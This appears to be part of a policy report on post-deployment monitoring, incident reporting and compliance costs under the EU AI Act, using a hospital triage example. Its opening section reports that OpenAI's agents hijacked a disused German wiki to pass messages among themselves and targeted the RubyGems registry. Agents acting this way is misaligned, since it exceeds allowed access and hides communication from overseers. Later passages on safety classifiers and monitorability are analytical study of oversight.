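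#### Incidents that outsiders found

The Hugging Face case was comparatively easy to report because the victim noticed it and OpenAI ran the models itself. Outside researchers had to uncover two other incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

In one case, agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that a Commission spokesperson confirmed it had received a report but wouldn't say when. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. The date matters because the Act requires reports "without undue delay". However, the Code's deadlines all depend on the type of harm, and nobody has shown that the agents caused measurable harm.

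In the other case, security researchers said that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reports that OpenAI filed no formal incident report. The company said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit a flaw. OpenAI may have been right not to file, since harmless use of a registry is not a serious incident. But it made that judgment itself, and the AI Office would have had nothing to check without the outside researchers. OpenAI has since introduced an internal framework meant to speed up its reporting.

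The AI Office's channel for downstream providers only partly helps with this, because it is for reporting alleged infringements, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). After the patient's death, the software firm would have a suspicious rating but no evidence that anyone had broken the law. It needs somewhere to report a possible fault without accusing its supplier.

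### What under-reporting in medicine suggests

Doctors have reported suspected side effects of drugs for decades, usually to a regulator or the manufacturer. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared these reports with the side effects researchers found by other means. The median share of side effects that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. For serious side effects, the median was lower in general practice, at 80%, but still 95% in hospitals.

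Suppose a fault in the triage model contributes to 50 deaths a year in different hospitals, and each death has a 6% chance of leading to a report. The provider could expect three reports, and the chance that it receives none is 0.94^50, or about 5%. If the fault contributes to only five deaths, the chance of receiving none is 73%. Each intermediary that fails to pass on some reports raises the chance that the provider hears nothing. If software firms pass on only half of the reports they get, that chance rises from 5% to 22% for the 50 deaths.

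Reports also can't show how common a fault is, though they can reveal that it exists. Three reports would suggest 50 deaths if 94% of deaths go unreported, but about 17 if 82% do and 150 if 98% do. A newspaper article about the assistant could also double the number of reports while the number of deaths stayed the same.

The comparison with drugs fails in several ways, some of which favour AI providers. After a single report, the provider of a hosted model may be able to search its logs for similar cases, and it can test the suspected fault directly with invented ones. A drug maker can't look up what a pill did inside a patient, and a doctor who suspects a side effect can't repeat the case a hundred times. One good report about a model can therefore be far more useful than one about a drug.

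Under-reporting is likely to be worse for AI faults than for drug side effects. A doctor can tell from the box which drug a patient took, but a nurse may not know which company's model is inside the triage assistant, or that it contains one at all. Medical schools teach students about side effects, while few hospitals have a routine for considering whether software caused a problem. Nobody who uses a model to commit a crime will report it. Waiting for reports is a weak substitute for monitoring, though acting on them remains one of the cheapest things a provider can do.

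### Models that change without notice

Hospitals and software firms can report only the faults they notice, and faults are much harder to notice when the model changes without their knowledge. A firm may test its assistant carefully in March and be running a different model in June.

The change can happen because of how software requests a model. A firm can request an alias, a general name that the provider redirects to newer versions, or a snapshot, a dated version that is supposed to stay the same. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat", for example, covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses this case to show that a model can change while its name stays the same. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users get but isn't publicly disclosed by the provider. Such an update can leave the model's parameters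 unchanged, as when the provider replaces a safety filter, rewrites the standing instructions or sends some requests to a smaller model.

Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers with public APIs and seven companies that host other firms' models. They scored the providers on 29 questions, using public documentation, terms of service and ordinary API access. They consulted archived copies from up to a year earlier where a page had changed or was incomplete. One of them assigned the scores, and the other checked whether the evidence supported them. On average, providers got 44% of the available points. OpenAI had the highest total, with 23 out of 37, and Meta the lowest, with 8.

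| What the provider does | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models dated or versioned names | 9 |
| Publishes release notes | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can stay on | 5 |
| Shows which snapshot each alias currently stands for | 2 |
| Marks safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the model in use is the one it tested | 0 |

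Release notes usually covered new models and prices. Only three or four of the nine providers (the paper gives both figures) described changes in how existing versions behaved. Most of these companies run serious safety tests and publish the results, but a customer can't confirm that the results apply to the model it uses today.

The study measures what companies disclose publicly, so it doesn't show how often silent updates happen. A large customer may also get private notices under its contract. But a small software firm will mostly depend on public documentation, and these results suggest that it could easily miss a change that affects its patients.

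The firm can partly protect itself by choosing a snapshot, but filters around the model can still change, and snapshots are eventually retired. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon listed it until 10 September. Customers therefore had different deadlines for moving, depending on the platform, and anyone investigating an old incident had different amounts of time to rerun it. A firm on an old snapshot may also miss a correction. If the provider fixes the way its model rates women's symptoms, the firm needs a notice that explains the fault and urges it to move.

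The firm can also keep a fixed set of test cases and run them every week. Suppose it has 500 descriptions of heart attacks, and the assistant rates 90% of them as urgent. If an update lowers the true rate to 85%, comparing runs from before and after the update has roughly a two-in-three chance of showing a statistically significant drop, treating the runs as independent samples. To have the same chance of detecting a drop of one percentage point, the firm would need almost 11,000 cases. It can detect large changes without the provider's help, but it will probably miss small ones, which still matter when hundreds of hospitals use the model.

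Abraham and Bucknall propose that the provider's duty depend on the kind of change. The provider would have to run new safety tests after a marked change in what the model can do or refuses to do. If answers to a large set of standard questions drifted past a threshold, it would have to update its documentation. If it replaced a filter, tool or set of standing instructions, it would have to disclose this within a fixed time.

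The last duty would help the triage firm most, but it could produce so many notices that nobody reads them. The firm needs to know whether an update is likely to affect medical advice, which the provider can often tell by running a few of its own tests on medical questions. Better disclosure is technically feasible. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so a customer can check that it is still using the version it tested. A hospital that runs downloaded weights on its own machine doesn't face unannounced updates, because nobody else can change its copy.

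### Flaw reports from outsiders

AI companies could learn of many faults before anyone is hurt if outsiders had a safe way to report them. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI lags far behind software security in providing one. A person who finds a security flaw in a web browser can usually report it to the maker under published rules and expect a fix. If the same person finds that a model gives dangerous medical advice, they may not know whom to tell, or whether the company will close their account for testing it.

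They propose a standard form for flaw reports, detailed enough for the company to reproduce the problem. Companies would run disclosure programmes that cover more than security holes, and would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. A central body would pass each report to everyone it concerns, since a trick that works on one model often works on others. For the triage fault, one researcher's report could then reach every software firm that uses the model, while a report from the hospital might get no further than its supplier.

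A flaw report doesn't require a victim or proof of cause, so it avoids the two main difficulties of reporting the patient's death. A doctor could send the provider twenty invented cases in which the model rates a woman's symptoms lower than a man's, without revealing anything about a real patient. This works for open-weight models too, because anyone can test a downloaded copy. But the doctor can find only faults that appear in tests, and wouldn't discover the software firm's instruction about the queue unless the firm gave the doctor access to the finished assistant.

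Contracts can discourage this work. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers prohibit benchmarking or restrict competing products in terms that might cover it. Cohere, which came second in their ranking, explicitly forbids using its service for benchmarking. The Code requires signatories to give selected evaluators access and not to retaliate against them, but a doctor with an ordinary account is unlikely to be selected. Abraham and Bucknall therefore want the law to protect anyone who tests a model in good faith for research or auditing, if they disclose their methods and notify the provider. Providers would have to sort through more poor reports, but they would also hear from people who know far more about emergency medicine than their own staff.

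## What the duties cost and who can afford them

When a doctor sends a provider twenty cases that its model got wrong, the company has to pay someone to read them. Most other steps, from writing scenarios to reviewing flagged conversations, also need staff or computing power. Who can afford all this depends on the mix of costs, because some stay much the same however many people use a model, while others rise with every request.

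### Fixed costs and costs that grow with use

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) separates the administrative costs of a rule, such as paperwork, from its substantive costs, such as redesigning a product to meet a standard. It also counts opportunity costs, meaning what a company could have earned by putting the same people and money to their most productive use.

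| Cost | Depends mainly on | Grows with use? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and tests | Number and capability of models | Hardly |
| Outside evaluators | Number and capability of models | Hardly |
| Reports to authorities | Number of models and incidents | A little |
| Classifiers | Volume of traffic | Almost in proportion |
| Human review | Number of flagged conversations | Yes, but good classifiers reduce it |
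| Secure storage | Volume of traffic, how long the provider keeps it | Yes, though much of the security is a fixed cost |
| Lost customers | How many customers refuse the terms | Yes |
| Delayed release | Expected income from the model | Yes |

Storing text is cheap. If a conversation takes up 20 kilobytes, a billion of them fill 20 terabytes, which cost €400 a month to store at €0.02 per gigabyte. Protecting the stored conversations costs more, and the largest cost may be the revenue lost when customers leave because they don't want the provider to keep anything.

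The cost of human review depends on the classifiers. In the earlier example of a billion conversations, reading everything the first classifier flagged would cost about €5 million at €60 an hour. The second check cuts this to about €96,000, so a provider can save a lot on reviewers by spending more on computing.

Delaying a release can cost more than all the staff combined. If a new model would bring in an extra €1 billion a year, each week of delay costs up to €19 million. The provider loses less if its customers wait for the model than if they sign a contract with a competitor in the meantime.

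### What the published estimates cover

The most detailed estimate for model providers comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit. It estimates the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, which the non-profit considered the strictest version then under negotiation. It assumes that each model would need five extra people for three months, at San Francisco salaries, and that the work would take a third longer for every tenfold increase in training compute.

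| Operations used in training | Internal tests | Outside evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Share of total investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | 0.07% |

The share falls because the investment grows much faster than the cost of the tests. The Future Society called the costs negligible and used that to argue for stricter rules. But several of its assumptions raise the estimated costs, such as that the first evaluation fails and the provider has to repeat it.

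However, the estimate leaves out most of the work after release, with no separate entries for classifiers, reviewing conversations or reporting incidents. The percentages also depend on what counts as investment. The Future Society included the purchase of chips and estimated an investment of €234 million for a model trained with 10^25 operations, whereas the European Commission puts the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros. If that cost were €40 million, the same €1 million of work would be 2.5% of it.

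A much higher figure, 17%, comes from a 2021 study. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites it as an upper estimate of the share of an AI system's total cost that could come from complying with the AI Act. The figure applies to products such as the triage assistant and predates the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it does not show what the Code costs OpenAI.

American estimates are usually in hours. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used several language models to estimate, from an early version of New York's RAISE bill, how much work compliance would require of one developer. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart opposed the bill, but even the highest estimate amounts to the work of fewer than two full-time employees.

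Official estimates are uncertain too. The US Commerce Department estimated that a proposed federal rule requiring quarterly reports from developers of advanced models would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides this among 15 companies and gets 333 hours each. Industry groups called the official figure far too low. Rinehart also obtained first-year estimates from three language models: 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. None of these figures comes from a company that recorded its hours while complying with such a rule.

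Brundage estimated that a company already taking reasonable steps against major risks would need no more than one extra programme manager, one lawyer and one engineer to comply with the safety part of the Code's second draft. He allowed that it might need more, though "certainly not several dozen". The exception was a target that tied engineering hours spent on certain safety tests to 75% of those spent on the company's largest other project. He thought this would force companies either to nearly double their engineering staff or to cut other work sharply. The final Code dropped the target, which had been his main reason for calling the draft infeasible.

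### The computing cost of classifiers

None of these estimates includes the cost of the computing power that classifiers use on every exchange, which can cost a large provider far more than three employees. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that an earlier system the company had tested added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its use in practice.

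The newer system works in two stages. A probe that needs very little computation checks all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a stronger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this adds about 1% to computing costs. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the system refuses 0.05% of real traffic. On a service with 100 million requests a day, refusals would fall from 380,000 to 50,000. That matters commercially because many refused users will have asked for something harmless.

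(The paper also reports a 40-fold saving in computing costs. That is a comparison with a single large classifier that reads every exchange in full, so it doesn't contradict the fall from 23% to 1%.)

Other providers may use more compute for safety checks. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning, in which a model works through a written policy before it judges an output, took up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. OpenAI also uses this method to check images and videos while its models are generating them, so the 16% and Anthropic's 1% cover different work. A probe doesn't help a provider that can't see the traffic.

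### The same programme at two companies

Suppose a frontier laboratory and a small developer each release one model a year that falls under the EU's rules for systemic risk. Both set up the same programme, which costs €3 million a year:

- €1 million for tests, outside evaluation and documentation, based on The Future Society's figures for a model at 10^25 operations
- €1.2 million for six people who monitor use, maintain the risk register and handle incident reports, at €200,000 each
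- €0.8 million for secure storage, reporting tools and lawyers

The laboratory spends €5 billion a year and the small developer €40 million. Each spends half its budget running models for customers and has to put classifiers on all customer traffic. The budgets and the last two items in the programme are invented.

| | Frontier laboratory | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programme | €3 million (0.06%) | €3 million (7.5%) |
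| Classifiers that add 1% | €25 million (0.5%) | €0.2 million (0.5%) |
| Total | €28 million (0.56%) | €3.2 million (8%) |
| Total if classifiers add 23% | €578 million (11.6%) | €7.6 million (19%) |

The fixed programme takes 125 times as large a share of the small developer's budget as of the large laboratory's. In practice, the laboratory would need a larger programme because it has more products and customers, but even one ten times the size would cost only 0.6% of its spending.

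The laboratory's total cost depends almost entirely on how efficient its classifiers are. Requiring more reports would barely change that total, but requiring an expensive check on every message could add hundreds of millions. As long as classifiers are cheap, the small developer's total depends more on reporting than on classifiers. The small developer can also save on development by using an existing safety model with downloadable weights, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

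The example leaves out lost customers and delay, which could change the result for either company. It also uses a developer near the bottom of the range the safety rules cover. Few companies with less than €40 million could train a model above the threshold from scratch. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites an Epoch AI count of 30 models above the threshold in early 2025. But the threshold is a fixed number of operations, so smaller companies will reach it as computing gets cheaper.

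### What experts and practitioners thought feasible

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey, conducted before the Code existed, of 76 experts on 27 measures that providers could take. At least 91% of the experts considered each measure technically feasible. Depending on the type of risk, 70% to 91% agreed that sharing information on incidents and security threats would be effective, and 51% to 84% agreed that filtering a model's inputs and outputs would be.

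The survey is good evidence that few specialists thought these measures technically impossible, but it is weak evidence about cost. Only six respondents (7.9%) worked in industry. Uuk and colleagues asked about each measure on the assumption that the law would require it, companies would carry it out well and competent regulators would supervise them. They had also looked for measures that some companies already used, which makes the high agreement on feasibility less surprising. They left practical obstacles such as limited resources to later research.

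The NIST publication by Rao and colleagues gives a less optimistic picture, partly because its three workshops in 2025 included people who build and run AI products. They described costs that come from not knowing what to do. One participant complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Without a standard, each company has to choose its own measurements, and these differ between products, so the company can't easily build one tool for all of them. A hospital's assistant and a bank's assistant may need separate monitoring even if they run on the same model.

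Money doesn't immediately solve the staffing problem either. Participants found it hard to hire qualified experts and train existing employees. One described waiting months for permission to begin a field study, even when the study was exempt from the full review for research on people. Others expected long tasks by AI agents to be especially expensive to monitor. Companies may also have to give up some performance to keep an agent's reasoning readable to monitors, a loss that one paper in the review calls a "monitorability tax".

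Many of the obstacles concern incentives. A company that sells monitoring as an extra feature needs customers who will pay for it, and a company that reports an incident may get bad publicity and no benefit. Rao and colleagues collected these views without measuring how common or expensive the problems are, so their work doesn't show whether a provider could afford a particular duty. It does suggest that a budget covering only salaries and computing will be too low, at least until standards exist.

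CSET compared the final Code with what companies were doing in July 2025 and concluded that the safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". It cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Almost no company had defined what level of risk was acceptable.

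This is compatible with Brundage's estimate of three extra employees, which applied only to companies that already had sound practices. He believed that most of the relevant companies had at least promised such practices. If CSET is right, many had not yet kept those promises and would have to pay for the missing work as well as the three employees. Most could still afford it, since half a million euros for internal tests is a small expense for a company that invests hundreds of millions in a model.

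### Industry complaints and the relief for small firms

European trade associations objected to the Code at every stage. ACT (2024), an association of app developers, warned that the extensive documentation required by the first draft could hit small and medium-sized firms hardest. It asked for standard templates and for duties that depend on a company's size and the risk of its model. Twelve digital associations said the third draft was a step in the right direction but insufficient because its reporting duties were still too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

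Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, acknowledged that the Code's final text was simpler and gave companies more freedom to choose their methods. It mainly objected to the duty to search for risks beyond the four that the Code specifies. It argued that there are often hardly any established methods for risks to fundamental rights and to society, so a company can't know when it has done enough.

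These complaints contain no cost figures, but the example above supports ACT's point about fixed costs. Bitkom also has a good point, because a cautious lawyer can always ask for an open-ended search to continue. A large company can handle that uncertainty by hiring a few more people. A small one may stay out of the market, or sign the Code and hope that nobody checks.

The final Code gives small firms some relief. Under its safety chapter, they should have simpler ways to comply, and they can ask the AI Office for help with evaluations. The exemption from outside evaluation for models "similarly safe" to one already assessed may also save them money. CSET points out that providers have to publish summaries of their safety documents only if a model could pose more risk than those already on the EU market. A small developer whose models are behind the leaders' may therefore never have to publish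 one, though the public then learns less about how it manages risk.

The rule on similarly safe models probably helps large companies more than small ones, because a provider has to know the other model well enough to compare it with its own. A laboratory can compare a minor update with its own previous model. A small developer releasing its first model has no earlier one to use, and it can't examine a competitor's closed model in enough detail. It might be able to use an open-weight model if someone has assessed one thoroughly.

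New York and California reserve their heaviest duties for developers with high revenue. New York's threshold for "large frontier developers" is $500 million in annual revenue, and companies that only use, host or build on other people's models do not count as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The software firm in the hospital example would have no duties under that law. California uses the same threshold and counts affiliates' revenue, the National Law Review reports, so a large group can't avoid the duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

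Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can pay, but a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A start-up could raise billions from investors, train one of the most capable models in the world and have hardly any revenue in its first year. Brundage made a similar criticism of the Code's second draft. It set a target for exploratory safety research of 10% of research hours at large companies, and 0% at small firms and companies that release only open-source models. He thought this treatment of open models was backwards, because a company that offers a model through an API can still change or withdraw it.

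Small firms could instead get help to do the same work more cheaply. Brundage suggested that companies share reporting channels and programmes that pay people for finding faults, and that they reuse the safety reports they already publish rather than rewrite them for the AI Office. Outside assessors could also spend a week inside a company every few months and then report to the EU. This would suit a small company that has never written a safety report, since the assessors would know the Code much better than its own staff.

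### Whether existing practice proves a duty affordable

Supporters of the duties often point out that leading companies already do much of the work, which is strong evidence that it is technically possible but weaker evidence about cost. A company that monitors its chat service has decided that monitoring is worth the cost for its own business at that time. It may want to protect its reputation or reassure large customers, while a small developer may have neither concern. A company can also stop a voluntary measure that becomes too expensive. Anthropic softened its 30-day storage rule within three months because business customers objected, and a legal duty might not have allowed that.

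The low estimates depend on this voluntary work, because Brundage and The Future Society counted only what a company would have to add to its existing practice. If competition led companies to cut their own safety work, the same legal duty would seem much more expensive, although the total work required would be unchanged.

Practice at less wealthy companies is better evidence of what most providers can afford. Writer is far smaller than OpenAI or Google, yet it disclosed more about the use of its models than either of them in the 2025 transparency index, so most providers can probably afford this kind of disclosure. There is no similar example of a small developer running the Code's whole programme, with outside evaluators and continuous monitoring.

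Companies may also skip a measure because they have no reason to take it, as participants in the NIST workshops explained, so low adoption doesn't show that the measure is unaffordable. Costs can fall quickly too. In 2025 a provider could reasonably say that classifiers adding 23% to its computing bill were too expensive for everyday use, but a year later Anthropic had a system that added 1%.

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to make other parts of compliance cheaper in the same way. AI systems could run evaluations, compile reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators. Although the two usually disagree about how much to regulate AI, they both propose laws with an "automatability trigger", which would take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work at an acceptable cost. This would protect small firms from rules that come too early.

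For the most severe risks, such a trigger could come too late, because a model might be able to help with a cyberattack before another model can reliably write the safety report. Someone would also have to measure the cost of compliance, and the companies that know it best would benefit from a high estimate. Automation would also do little to keep customers who don't want anyone to store their data.

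## Dividing the work among providers, deployers, hosts and governments

The cost of a precaution depends on who takes it. If the triage model underrates heart attacks in women, its provider can correct the fault once for every customer, while each hospital would have to pay nurses to recheck the ratings. The economic analysis of accident law therefore places responsibility on the "least-cost avoider", whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes this principle from a 1987 work by the economist Steven Shavell, but adds that when several parties can each reduce the harm, exempting one of them from responsibility encourages that party to do too little.

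### Why nobody is cheapest for every fault

Suppose ten software firms have built triage assistants on the model, and 200 hospitals use them. The table gives invented costs of dealing with the fault for one year.

| Who acts | What they do | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | Retrains and retests the model | €300,000 |
| Ten software firms | Each adds a correction to its own assistant | €500,000 |
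| 200 hospitals | Each has a second nurse check women with chest pain | €4 million |

Repair by the provider is the cheapest option, but someone has to find the fault first. The surest way is to compare the ratings with later diagnoses, which the hospitals hold. If 20 hospitals each spend €5,000 on the comparison, finding and repairing the fault costs €400,000. The provider might also find the fault by testing invented cases, but only if it already suspected that a patient's sex affected the ratings.

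Other faults are easiest for other parties to prevent. The software firm can take a minute to delete an instruction to keep the urgent queue short, and only the hospital can give its tired nurses a break. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) likewise concludes that nobody in the chain has a complete picture.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites economic studies which find that the developer can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. According to these studies, the operator can do less to prevent harm as a model becomes more autonomous, or as the developer's knowledge exceeds the operator's. This argument is convincing for a coding agent that breaks into another company's network within minutes, but less so for triage, where a nurse sees every rating before anyone acts on it.

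### When a rule on one party lowers safety

A rule for one company also changes what the other companies choose to do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a game between a model provider and a firm that adapts the model. The moves come in a fixed order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the provider, the firm or both.
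2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue. The provider gets a share δ.
3. The provider brings the technology to a safety level β₀.
4. The firm raises it to a final level β₁.
5. The product earns revenue rβ₁, which the companies split as agreed.

Either company can walk away, and then both earn nothing. Otherwise their profits are:

provider: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

firm: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

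The constants c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. Because the costs are quadratic, each further increase in safety costs more than the last. The results below follow from these formulas if r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally.

| Minimum safety level | Provider adds | Firm adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
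| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the firm | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.38 for the firm | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 1 for the firm | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the provider, 1 for the firm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the companies reach a safety level of 0.50. If the law requires the firm to reach 0.49, the provider can stop investing, because the firm will make up the difference as long as it doesn't lose money. The provider saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.005 in revenue. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the firm makes the product less safe than having no rule.

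A minimum at or above the level the companies would have reached anyway can't have this effect. But Laufer and colleagues prove that there is always a lower minimum that does, as long as both companies receive part of the revenue. A strict rule for the firm alone raises safety, though in this example it leaves the firm with no profit.

Both companies would earn more if both did more safety work, but the downstream firm moves last and could save money by doing less than it promised. Rules for both companies work better because a legal minimum makes that promise credible. In the Fast Company Middle East article *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares a rule for downstream firms alone to a food law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers. He adds that the game does not measure the effect of any existing law.

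A newer model, from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), does not reproduce the harmful effect. In it, one provider serves several competing firms. The provider invests in safety, then bargains with each firm over the price of access. The firms then add their own safety training and compete for customers. When the provider invests more in safety, the firms invest less, but total safety never falls. A minimum safety requirement for the firms has no effect if it is below the level they would reach anyway. Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues using a simpler cost formula and not modelling competition and bargaining directly.

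Tsoy also finds that a provider may invest too little if left alone. Suppose an improvement is worth €100,000 to each of ten firms, but the provider can collect only 30% of that value through higher prices. It will spend at most €300,000 on an improvement worth €1 million in total. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider more, but each bargains separately. Requirements for the provider or the firms can raise safety, although very strict ones may lead firms to stop using the model or the provider to leave the market.

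Both models are theoretical and use formulas that the researchers chose rather than estimated from companies' behaviour. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks. The two models differ on whether a weak rule for downstream firms does harm, but neither gives a reason to exempt the provider.

Under EU law, when a model is below the threshold for systemic risk, only the firm that builds a high-risk system on it will have to deal with the risks of use. This is the closest EU law comes to the arrangement that worries Laufer. For the most capable models, both the model's provider and that firm will have duties.

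### Four arrangements in the emergency department

There are four main ways to divide the work. The table applies them to three failures in the hospital example.

| Arrangement | The model underrates women | The firm's instruction shortens the queue | Tired nurses miss errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider responsible throughout | Provider can repair it but may never learn of it | Provider sees it only if contracts and access allow | Provider can only warn |
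| Firm and hospital responsible for use | Hospital may notice it but can't repair the model | Firm deletes it | Hospital changes its working practice |
| Shared duties and compulsory exchange of information | Hospital reports it, provider repairs it | Provider warns of the effect, firm deletes it | Hospital acts on error rates that it gets from the firm |
| Public body joins the data | The body finds it across hospitals, provider repairs it | The body may notice that one firm's product does worse | The body may notice hospitals with worse results |

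The studies of least-cost avoiders support making the provider responsible throughout, and this is easy to supervise because there are few providers. The best objection comes from Mozilla's 2022 position paper on the draft Act, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The paper describes a hypothetical company that uses a hosted model to summarise job applicants' writing samples and trains it further on samples from earlier applicants. The provider doesn't know what the summaries are for and never sees those samples, so it can't test the system properly or plan how people should oversee it.

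One option is to make deployers responsible for how a model is used. Microsoft argued for something close to this in 2025, as Engler had in 2022. It gives the work to those who know the patients and nurses. But the recruiting company in Mozilla's example can't document how the provider trained the model, because that information may be a trade secret. Mozilla also feared that small firms would carry the burden for some of the world's largest companies. A provider could avoid responsibility by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, even if customers ignored the exclusion.

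Mozilla's proposal gave each task to the party best placed to do it. The provider would manage the risks of the model's design and pass on what its customers need, and the company that adapts the model would test it in realistic conditions and arrange human oversight. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) supports a stronger version, in which developer and deployer are jointly liable. The developer could avoid liability only by disclosing enough about what went into the model.

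EU law already requires the provider to supply documentation, but no matching rule requires the hospital's results to be sent back to the provider. A compulsory report could be short and would not need patients' names. The firm would report which model version it uses and any instruction that affects urgency ratings, and the hospital would report how many men and how many women with heart attacks the assistant had rated as urgent.

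The main weakness of dividing the work is that each party can blame the others when something goes wrong. A law can reduce this problem by naming one party for each task, but it can't name one for faults that nobody foresaw. Small hospitals may also send unreliable figures, or none.

A public body that combines data from many hospitals could recognise a fault that a single hospital may have too few cases to detect. Suppose the 650 heart attacks in the earlier invented table come from ten hospitals of equal size. Each treats 40 men and 25 women, and its assistant rates 38 of the men and 20 of the women as urgent. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the hospital might reasonably ignore it. In the combined figures for all ten hospitals, the same gap is far too large to be chance.

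*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) recommends that governments connect three kinds of information: which products and industries use a model, how people use those products, and what harm follows. Cloud hosts could report the volume of use by industry and region. Software firms could report what people use a product for and how much it relies on tools such as a web browser. A government could start cheaply by collecting public reports of harm, then ask companies for figures, and make reporting compulsory where companies won't give safety-critical information it needs.

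There are precedents in other fields. The US Food and Drug Administration links doctors' individual observations to the effects of drugs across the population, and the British statistics office receives aggregated data from payment companies. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the record is mixed. For example, accident investigation boards have sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries.

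They also list objections: prompts contain private information, somebody has to pay, reports of misuse could teach criminals new methods, and figures on usage could help competitors. The most serious objection is political. In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024), two of the same authors, warn that a government that scans people's conversations with AI limits their political freedom, especially where politics is becoming more authoritarian. They mention the option of monitoring use only at businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. For triage, the public body would need counts from hospitals but no conversations.

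This arrangement finds faults that the other three may miss, but it only works if the companies have duties too, because the public body can't repair a model. The software firms would also have to tell the body which model each assistant uses. For this example, shared duties with a small public body that pools the figures seem the best choice. For chemical weapons, pooled hospital data would add almost nothing, because the provider can test most of the danger itself.

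### Whether downstream firms could do their share

Every arrangement except the first gives substantial work to the companies that build products. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) examines how people who do this work deal with AI failures. It draws on interviews with 16 developers, a survey of 86 practitioners and an analysis of 874 cases from the AI Incident Database.

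In the survey, 85% agreed that gaps in evaluation tools and benchmarks were a challenge, and the same share agreed about gaps in monitoring systems. Lack of staff was a challenge for 83%, and unclear policies were for 79%. Respondents gave poor documentation of the models they build on a difficulty score of 4.26 out of 5, one of the two highest. One interviewee complained, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough." Some tested a model by trying a few random questions. Collecting users' feedback about failures was the least common practice in the survey, and about 13% never did it.

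Developers may be able to do the tasks that these figures show they find difficult. About three quarters of the respondents said that building test sets for AI failures was a regular or high-priority task. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and relied on what they said about themselves. Nearly half had only one or two years' experience with deep learning. The study was about general software, and Gao and colleagues warn that its findings may not apply to safety-critical systems, which have stricter rules. A maker of medical software is probably better prepared than these respondents, but a hospital that buys the assistant because it doesn't build software may be less prepared.

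The incidents are further evidence for sharing the work. More than half involved unreliable models, 31% involved irresponsible or unintended use or too much reliance on the product, and 15% involved both. A rule for one party would leave part of the cause untouched in that last group. (These are shares of reported cases only.)

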